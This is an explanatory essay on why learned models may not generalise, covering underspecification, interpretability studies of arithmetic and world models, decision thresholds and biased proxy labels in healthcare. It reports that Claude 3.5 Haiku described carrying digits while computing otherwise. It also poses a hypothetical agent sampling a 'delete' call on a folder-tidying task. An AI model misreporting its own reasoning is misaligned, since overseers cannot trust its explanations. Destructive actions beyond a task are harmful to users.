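Suppose an alert uses three yes-or-no signs, which have eight possible combinations, and the records cover six of them. The correct answers for the two missing combinations could be any of four pairs. Whatever the alert predicts, it will be right about both combinations under one pair, right about only one under two pairs, and wrong about both under the remaining pair. If all four pairs are equally likely, every method averages 50 per cent accuracy on the missing combinations, even one that predicts the opposite of the pattern in the records.

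The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalises this result. No learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when performance is averaged over all conceivable problems. Anyone who claims that a learned component will work on new inputs is therefore assuming something about the problem.

Some methods can still work better than others in practice, despite the theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems occur in the real world. Almost all conceivable data sets are as patternless as random labels, and people don't need models for those. The theorem is also compatible with the Hoeffding bound, which holds for every distribution but limits only the gap between observed and true error. A useless model that is wrong half the time on both the sample and new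 cases still satisfies the bound.

It is less clear whether a single bias works well across many kinds of task. Wilson notes that one network design, the transformer, has replaced specialised designs in many fields, and attributes this to its preference for compressible patterns, which real data tend to contain. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite 2025 work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of common networks suits image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables. Hospital records are often tables, so success with photographs is weak evidence that an infection alert will work.

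### Equal test scores, different models

A network's random starting parameters can also affect which pattern it learns. If the model with two blood-test machines starts from the weights 0.5 and −0.5 instead of zero, gradient descent adds 1 to each and stops at 1.5 and 0.5. Both versions predict perfectly for every patient whose readings agree, so testing on such patients cannot reveal the difference.

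*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good test scores. One of its examples is an epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person remains infectious. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.1, and so does a β of 0.6 with a D of 2. Early case counts therefore fit both pairs equally well, but the standard equations predict that about 15 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 1.5 per cent with the second.

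To look for the same problem in practical systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained each model repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They checked that the resulting models scored nearly equally on an ordinary test set, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen or altered to probe a particular behaviour.

The clearest results came from image recognition. Fifty copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies' scores on ordinary images did little to predict which would do best on the pixelated ones. Thirty copies of a larger network, pretrained on more data, were more accurate, but their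 standard deviation still rose from 0.1 points on ordinary images to 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. The standard deviation grew less on photographs of objects in unusual settings, where it was about twice as large as on ordinary images for the first network and five times as large for the second.

The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Among ten models for classifying skin conditions, accuracy seemed to vary by more than chance for one skin type (p = 0.03), but chance could account for the variation in the other groups tested. D'Amour and colleagues describe the skin results as exploratory. They also report signs of underspecification in 15 models they trained to predict kidney injury, using five seeds for each of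 three network designs.

For language, they pretrained five copies of the model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times, giving 100 models per task. When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy on a standard test ranged only from 83.4 to 84.4 per cent, but their results on most stress tests varied far more. This replicated earlier studies that had changed the seed for fine-tuning, and showed that the pretraining seed matters too. On a sentence-similarity task, the models differed in how closely their associations between gender and occupation followed US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and had little relation to how well a model performed the task.

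A flaw in the training data that rewards the wrong pattern tends to affect every run similarly, and a preference for simple cues can make it worse. When a procedure is instead underspecified, some runs may produce a model with the required behaviour, but the ordinary test score doesn't identify them. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour an application needs. They add that a stress-test result applies to the individual trained model, not to its design or training method. A hospital that retrained its alert with a new seed would have to repeat the stress tests, even if the accuracy stayed the same.

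## What the learned patterns look like inside a model

Two versions of an infection alert can score equally well on a test set while relying on different signs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the calculations inside a model to try to find out what it relies on. They can print every parameter and intermediate number, but working out what the numbers stand for is difficult.

### Features as directions

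When a network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its activation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that a single unit often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. This makes a network harder to interpret than if, for example, one unit responded only to fever and another only to fast breathing. The suspected reason for the mixing, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more features than it has units, so it spreads each feature over many units.

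Researchers therefore look for features in combinations of units. A layer with two units produces two activations, which are the coordinates of a point on a flat sheet, and a feature can be a direction on that sheet. In this invented example, three features share two units because their directions are 120 degrees apart:

fever: (1, 0)

fast breathing: (−0.5, 0.87)

low blood pressure: (−0.5, −0.87)

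The next layer calculates how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results and replacing a negative total with 0. For a patient with only a fever, the activations are (1, 0), and the results are 1 for fever and 0 for the other two signs. For a patient with both a fever and fast breathing, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the result for each of these signs is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition works well as long as few features are present at once.

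### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a larger model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they use only a weighted sum of the activations, so a successful linear probe shows that the property lies along a direction. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used probes to find where Llama3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, computes the answers to problems such as "226 − 68 =". The probes could predict the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the network.

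A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. For example, if an infection alert receives the ward number as an input, a probe might recover that number from the activations even though the risk score hardly depends on it. To find out what the output depends on, researchers change some activations and let the model finish its calculation. To study how a model answers "226 − 68 =", Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activations for "21 + 17 =" and copied those of one component into the calculation for "226 − 68 =". If this makes 158 less probable or 38 more probable, the component matters to the answer. This method is called activation patching. In ablation, which is related, researchers replace activations with zeros or averages.

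Interventions can also test whether a model reaches an answer in several steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state as Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that features for Texas were active during the calculation. When the researchers suppressed these and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Its answer therefore depends at least partly on an intermediate step that represents the state, although they also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin active at the same time.

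### A network that learned a rule

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how a small transformer performs one task, addition modulo 113. Sums wrap around to 0 at 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

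The network adds numbers by adding angles. It places each number on a circle divided into 113 equal steps, and it does this in several arrangements. In one of them, the number a is 14 × a steps from the start. The number 100 is therefore 1,400 steps along, which is 12 full turns plus 44 steps, and this puts it at step 44. The number 50 is at step 22. Adding the two positions gives step 66, which is the position of 37.

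The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry. Here w is the angle by which the position moves when a number increases by 1, which is 14 steps in this arrangement:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single arrangement does not separate the answers clearly. With 14 steps per number, an answer wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps is almost a full turn. The network therefore adds the scores from five arrangements, or frequencies, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps per number. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

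Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing or replacing parts of the network's computation. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything else. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with values calculated from sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy did not change.

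Knowing the method also let the researchers track how it developed during training. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually came to use the trigonometric method on those pairs, but its results on other pairs stayed poor because the memorised answers still interfered. Accuracy on the other pairs jumped only when those answers faded. Memorisation and the trigonometric method both fit the training data, but the trigonometric method needs smaller weights, and training penalised large weights. Without that penalty or some other form of regularisation, the network did not generalise.

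### Arithmetic from many partial rules

A language model learns arithmetic only as a small part of learning to predict text. Nikankin and colleagues examined how Llama3-8B adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides two numbers. A few components copy information about the numbers and the operation to the equals sign, where later layers produce the answer. About 200 units in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent of the units there, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

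Many of these units respond to a simple numerical pattern. One responds to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more probable. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or when the answer has a certain remainder after division. No single unit identifies the answer, but their effects add up. Suppose one unit makes answers from 150 to 180 more probable, a second does the same for answers from 140 to 165, and a third for answers ending in 8. Only 158 is made more probable by all three. The researchers call this method a "bag of heuristics". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that helps but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

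The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the most important units into types of heuristic and then switched off one type at a time. On problems where that heuristic should apply, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several heuristics supporting each answer. The model made mistakes because the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, not because too few heuristics were relevant. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristics on average.

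To see how the heuristics develop, the researchers studied Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose developers published copies of its parameters from different stages of training. The heuristics already produced most of the correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and training gradually added more heuristics. The researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced, unlike in the modular-addition network, which memorised first and learned a rule later.

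The researchers defined the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people could recognise, so they may have missed patterns that are harder to describe. They also studied models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that receives the digits separately might learn a method closer to written addition.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained a replacement model with 30 million features to imitate many of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal calculations. Only a small number of these features are active at any time. The researchers could then trace which features influenced one another and the output. The replacement might reach the same answer as the original in a different way, so they tested their explanations by altering the original model's internal calculations.

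To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku follows two main routes at once. One estimates the size of the answer and arrives at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and applies what is in effect a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. In this simplified picture, an estimate that is off by less than 5 still gives the correct answer, but a larger error would make the answer wrong by at least 10.

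When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6. The model answered 91 instead, so the two-route explanation is incomplete even for this one sum.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 encodes a memorised fact about two digits, but it can also help the model answer correctly when there is no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implies a "year zero" of 1959, just before the model had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the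 one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had obtained 95, it described the school method of adding the last digits, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The same internal features were active as before, so this description did not match the calculation. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition by a separate process. A model's own explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

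Rules and heuristics are not sharply distinct. A feature for the last digit repeats every 10 numbers, much as the positions in the modular-addition network repeat every 113. Combining that feature with a good enough estimate always gives the right answer. However, the small network was trained on only one task, with a limited set of inputs and a strong penalty on large weights. Its clean rule is evidence that gradient descent can find such rules, but not that it usually does so in a large model.

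### World models

A model that has learned the rules of some part of the world should be able to use them in tasks it did not train on. Researchers often express this idea by asking whether a network has a world model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. In the board game Othello, the input is the list of moves so far, and the state is the resulting position of the pieces. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position.

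The inductive bias probe tests how a trained network extends a few new examples to other cases. For Othello, the researchers gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network further, or fine-tuned it, on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should make the same prediction for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should often make different predictions when the positions differ.

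A transformer trained to predict Othello moves chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. On scales where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating the same positions alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. The same network without training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures training had not made it rely more on the board. The trained network was especially poor at distinguishing positions that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it often tracks only enough of the board to find the legal moves.

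Training on Othello games still helped the transformer with a new task. When fine-tuned to report which player had more pieces, the version trained on games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the version without that training. A network can therefore learn a good deal about the board without relying on the complete position for every new task.

### Orbits without Newton's law

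Vafa and colleagues based their main experiment on the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions of their positions. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

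Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned the transformer on small data sets in which the correct output depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state in Newton's theory. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

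In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions elsewhere were poor. They then fine-tuned it on a larger collection of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces. This produced a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

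This result shows that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law. It does not mean that the network contained a nested cosine, because symbolic regression will produce some formula for almost any set of numbers. For comparison, the researchers used a simple method that was given the true state at each point and predicted the force from the two most similar known cases. The program recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples, so the test could find it.

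The orbit of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the training data may not have contained everything needed to calculate the force. The design of the force test partly addresses this objection. For each solar system in the larger test, the network received the true force at two points, and because the masses stay constant, it only had to learn how the force changes with distance. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and again did not recover Newton's law.

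In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received a planet's positions and 10 of the 450 force values, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. However, the models were not told that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognise that Newton's law was useful, which is harder than applying it on request.

### A transformer that represents forces

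Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the earlier network's design prevented it from learning Newton's law. They changed three things.

The first was the format of the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones, so it had to learn from the data which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. Without accurate positions, a network cannot calculate the distances it needs to work out the force. Liu and colleagues solved this by using continuous numbers as coordinates.

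Continuous coordinates also allowed small errors to accumulate, because the network uses each predicted position to predict the next. In some trials, the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens for every size of data set they tried.

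These two changes produced accurate predictions, but the network still represented orbits in Kepler's way. The third change was to limit how many past positions it could use. In Newton's theory, a planet's recent motion and the force acting on it determine where it goes next. For a short time step Δt, this is approximately:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

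The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a network that knows the force needs only two positions. The researchers trained networks with different limits and used linear probes to look for forces and for the measurements that define an ellipse:

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse | Accuracy of long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | lower |
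| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | higher |

A network given 100 positions could fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, while a network given only two could not and represented the force instead. Fitting an ellipse gave better long-range predictions because errors in individual positions mattered less. An engineer who chose between these networks by accuracy alone would therefore pick the one that represents forces less precisely.

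The reply shows that a transformer can learn to represent gravitational force, but in a simpler setting. Every planet in Liu and colleagues' simulations orbited a star with the same gravitational pull, whereas the stars in the earlier work ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. If the star's mass is unknown, two positions are not enough to predict the next one, because they show roughly how fast the planet is moving but not how strongly the star pulls on it. The evidence that the network learned Newton's law also comes from linear probes, which show that the force is represented in the activations but not whether the network uses it to calculate the next position.

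Both groups agree that excellent predictions do not prove that a network has learned the underlying law. They differ mainly on what can be done about it. Liu and colleagues' solution required researchers to know in advance that two positions should be enough. The number of positions a network uses could matter when conditions change. If a collision pushed a planet onto a new path, a network that fits an ellipse to 100 past positions would be using points from two different orbits, while a network that calculates the local force from two positions should recover almost immediately. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of advantage in unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation.

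### How much of a model researchers can explain

The most complete explanations are of small networks that do one task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a small network trained to multiply modulo a prime number uses logarithms to convert the multiplication into addition. Earlier researchers had thought that its method was less interpretable than the addition network's, because they analysed it with mathematics suited to addition, which made its activations seem to involve every frequency at once. Only a few frequencies appear when the analysis is suited to multiplication.

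The same trick works by hand modulo 7, where every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. The finding is encouraging because a calculation that looked very complicated had a simple description. It also means that failing to find a rule in a network is weak evidence that there isn't one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on modular addition with pictures also uses repeating features and trigonometric identities, so this kind of solution is not limited to networks that process text.

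Explanations of large models are much less complete. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even in those cases, they said, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller language model on text where the original had predicted the next token correctly but without high confidence. The replacement's most likely token matched the original's in half the cases. These figures are for models and methods from early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones.

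Some of the gaps come from the method itself. It shows what information passes from one part of the text to another, but not why the model moves it. It also produces a separate diagram for each prompt, so an explanation of one answer may not hold for the next. A diagram often has hundreds of features even after the researchers have removed the less important ones, and people then have to group and name those that remain. Probes also depend on people, who have to decide beforehand what to look for.

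A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues shows how the method could be useful to a hospital. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to check. It suggested vision problems, which can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active in the model, although the prompt did not mention the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. This is good evidence that the suspected diagnosis affected the answer. But in other medical cases, the researchers found many heuristics working in parallel, some less clinically sound than others.

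## From a model's output to a decision

A score of 0.08 from the infection alert means that about 8 in every 100 patients with that score are expected to develop a serious infection. Whether a nurse should leave another patient to check on one of them also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and the patient records don't contain that information.

### Setting the alarm level

The cost of a false alarm is C_FP and the cost of a miss is C_FN, after the technical terms "false positive" and "false negative". Each one counts the extra harm compared with the right decision for that patient. If the probability of illness is p, the average cost of each option is:

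sounding the alert: (1 − p) × C_FP

staying silent: p × C_FN

Sounding the alert is better when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Rearranging this gives a threshold:

sound the alert when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for an alert is a risk of 1/20, or 5 per cent. Among 200 patients with a risk of 8 per cent, about 16 will be ill and 184 well. Not alerting for any of them would do as much harm as 16 × 19 = 304 false alarms, while alerting for all of them would cause 184. Among 200 patients with a risk of 3 per cent, not alerting would do as much harm as 114 false alarms, while alerting would cause 194.

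The threshold depends only on how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. Treating both as equally bad gives a threshold of 50 per cent, which also maximises accuracy. An alert tuned for accuracy would therefore not go off for a patient with a 40 per cent chance of a serious infection.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, derives a more general rule. Suppose a share q of the people with identical data have the outcome in question, and S(a, y) is the cost of action a when the outcome is y. The best action for that group is the one that minimises:

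q × S(a, 1) + (1 − q) × S(a, 0)

People must judge how bad each kind of error is, but once they have, arithmetic determines the action. Recht calls this "metrical determinism". Doctors who consider a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold for acting at a probability of 1 per cent. The rule also needs probabilities that match real frequencies, which many models do not provide.

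### Ranking, planning and sampling

A ward with time for only ten extra visits per shift can't visit every patient whose risk is above 5 per cent. It can rank the patients by score and visit the top ten. A patient with a 12 per cent risk might then get a visit on Monday but not on Tuesday, when ten others have higher scores.

Search engines rank results but leave the user to choose among them. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* distinguishes systems that act automatically, prompt a person to act, or only organise information. It recommends automation when predictions are reliable or mistakes do little harm, and prompts when mistakes do serious harm and the prompts are infrequent.

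A self-driving vehicle can keep its speed, slow down or brake hard. Suppose its camera model gives a shape on the road a 98 per cent chance of being a plastic bag and a 2 per cent chance of being a person, and its planning software picks the option with the lowest average harm score, weighted by those chances. In this invented example, keeping speed scores 1,000 if the shape is a person and 0 if it is a bag, an average of 20. Braking hard scores 30 in either case because another car might hit the vehicle from behind. Slowing down scores 53 for a person and 3 for a bag, an average of 4, so the software slows the vehicle. If it had used only the most likely label, it would have kept the vehicle's speed.

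Slowing down also gives the vehicle time to gather information. If a vehicle cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend that it slow down and move closer, which may allow the vision system to recognise the object.

An agent built on a language model chooses its actions by writing text. The model writes a tool call one token at a time, and other software recognises the format and runs the tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder, and the model gives the next token a probability of 0.70 for "list", 0.25 for "move" and 0.05 for "delete". The software usually samples, drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, so about one run in 20 would start by deleting something.

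Developers can change these odds with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "delete" falls from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the software almost always picks "list".

These probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, not which action is likely to succeed. Sampling from them doesn't account for the harm of deleting the wrong file. In a long task, a bad choice also affects every later step. Training can make destructive calls rarer by giving them low rewards, and the surrounding software can ask the user to confirm a deletion.

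### What the label measures

The cost rule uses the probability of illness, but a model learns the probability of whatever its training data records as illness. In the infection alert's data, a patient is labeled infected only if doctors confirmed an infection within 24 hours, so an infected patient whom nobody tested is labeled uninfected. A label that stands in for what people want to know is called a proxy.

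The best-known example of a harmful proxy comes from a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes offer help such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

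The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the next year's medical spending. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, spending that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

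The difference arose because annual health spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts spending accurately will tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient.

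The researchers then simulated an algorithm without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients nearest the cut-off were equally ill. With a cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Researchers trained new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending with the cost label and 12.1 per cent with the chronic-conditions label. Switching from cost to chronic conditions made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but nearly doubled the share of Black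 patients it selected.

Ordinary checks could easily have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured label. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not realise that their proxy concealed it.

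### What happened after the study

The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*). Scientific American reported in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that the researchers were working with the developer on the problem. According to a later article in the Bengali science magazine Bigganchinta, *কৃত্রিম বুদ্ধিমত্তার ভুল*, changing the label reduced the bias by 84 per cent. This figure is second-hand and does not show which patients hospitals enrolled afterwards.

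The study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, a limitation that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* emphasises. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted costs. Researchers continued to work on cost prediction after 2019, as in Crowley, Perloff and colleagues' *Challenges in predicting future high-cost patients for care management interventions* (2023). Cost can be a sensible target for a programme that aims to save money, but it is a poor one for finding the patients who most need care.

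In 2024 the US health department issued a rule on discrimination by algorithms. The final wording recognises "reasonable efforts" by healthcare providers to identify and reduce bias, according to the American College of Radiology's *HHS Updates Regulations on Nondiscrimination and Algorithm Use*. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) writes that federal requirements are narrowing while health systems adopt AI faster than they develop ways to detect unfair results. He therefore urges hospital leaders to check for unequal effects before they buy a tool, and offers sample contract clauses for vendors.

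### Mistakes in the labels

Even a well-chosen label can contain errors. Suppose a share r of some group of patients are truly ill, doctors record a share m of the ill patients as well, and they record a share f of the well patients as ill. The rate in the records is then:

recorded rate = r × (1 − m) + (1 − r) × f

If 6 per cent of the group are ill and doctors overlook a fifth of the infections, the recorded rate is 4.8 per cent. A model that fits the records perfectly will not trigger an alert for this group, although the group's true risk is above the 5 per cent threshold. More records with the same errors wouldn't help, and the model would look correct when tested on records from the same hospital.

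The errors are harder to notice if they partly cancel out. If doctors also wrongly record 2 per cent of the well patients as infected, the recorded rate rises to about 6.7 per cent, close to the true rate for the whole group. The model may still have learned the wrong signs, for instance if doctors tend to overlook infections in patients without a fever.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with medical images. If experts cannot see the traces a disease leaves in an image, they will label the image healthy, and a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. Labels based on how each patient's disease later developed would avoid this, but they have a different weakness, because treatment can change what happens to the patient.

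### When decisions change the data

A successful alert can spoil the data used to train its replacement. Suppose patients with very fast breathing have a 10 per cent risk of a serious infection. The alert sounds, nurses respond, and early treatment stops 60 per cent of these infections before doctors confirm them. The records then show an infection rate of 4 per cent. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the early treatment, the new alert will not sound for such patients, and their risk will return to 10 per cent.

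This is a feedback loop, in which decisions shape the data used to train the next model. *Planning for Mistakes* calls the underlying problem "missing counterfactuals", since the data usually don't show what would have happened after a different action. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. The hospital could record who was treated and compare them with similar patients who were not. Choosing at random who gets a visit would give a clearer comparison, but doctors could reasonably refuse to do this for patients who may be seriously ill.

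Feedback can also make a false pattern appear true. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 households, and 5 per cent in each commit benefit fraud. Inspectors check 800 households in the first district and 200 in the second, and find 40 and 10 cases. A model that treats every unchecked household as honest will rate the first district four times as risky. If the agency then sends most of its inspectors there, they will find most of the new cases there too. Dividing the cases by the number of inspections would show that the rates are equal, but only while inspectors keep visiting both districts.

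O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that real fraud models have this flaw because agencies train them on past enforcement, which focused on poor and minority households. A decision can also affect the outcome that a model predicts. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, so a court that sets high bail because of a high risk score may help make the prediction come true.

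### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems and examined eight especially consequential ones. They looked for seven flaws, including poor proxies, data from the wrong population and no workable way to appeal, and report concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every case. They chose the cases for their importance, so the findings do not show how common the flaws are among such systems generally.

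The February 2023 draft of "Against Predictive Optimization" called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the version published in 2024 instead says that problems with the practice cause it "to fail on its own terms". Both the draft and the paper's online summary argue that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, so that the public doesn't have to prove it harmful afterwards.

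Wang and colleagues also object that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A weather forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and its benefit is obvious. Supporters of prediction compare some policy choices to this one, but Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem of this kind.

The right threshold for the infection alert depends on how much harm a nurse's visit prevents. Suppose a visit counts as a loss of 1 and an untreated infection as a loss of 20. If a visit prevents all the harm, it saves 20 for each ill patient and is worthwhile above a risk of 5 per cent, the original threshold. If it prevents only half the harm, it saves 10 and is worthwhile only above 10 per cent. The hospital cannot learn from the risk score which threshold is right, because the score doesn't measure how well the treatment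 works.

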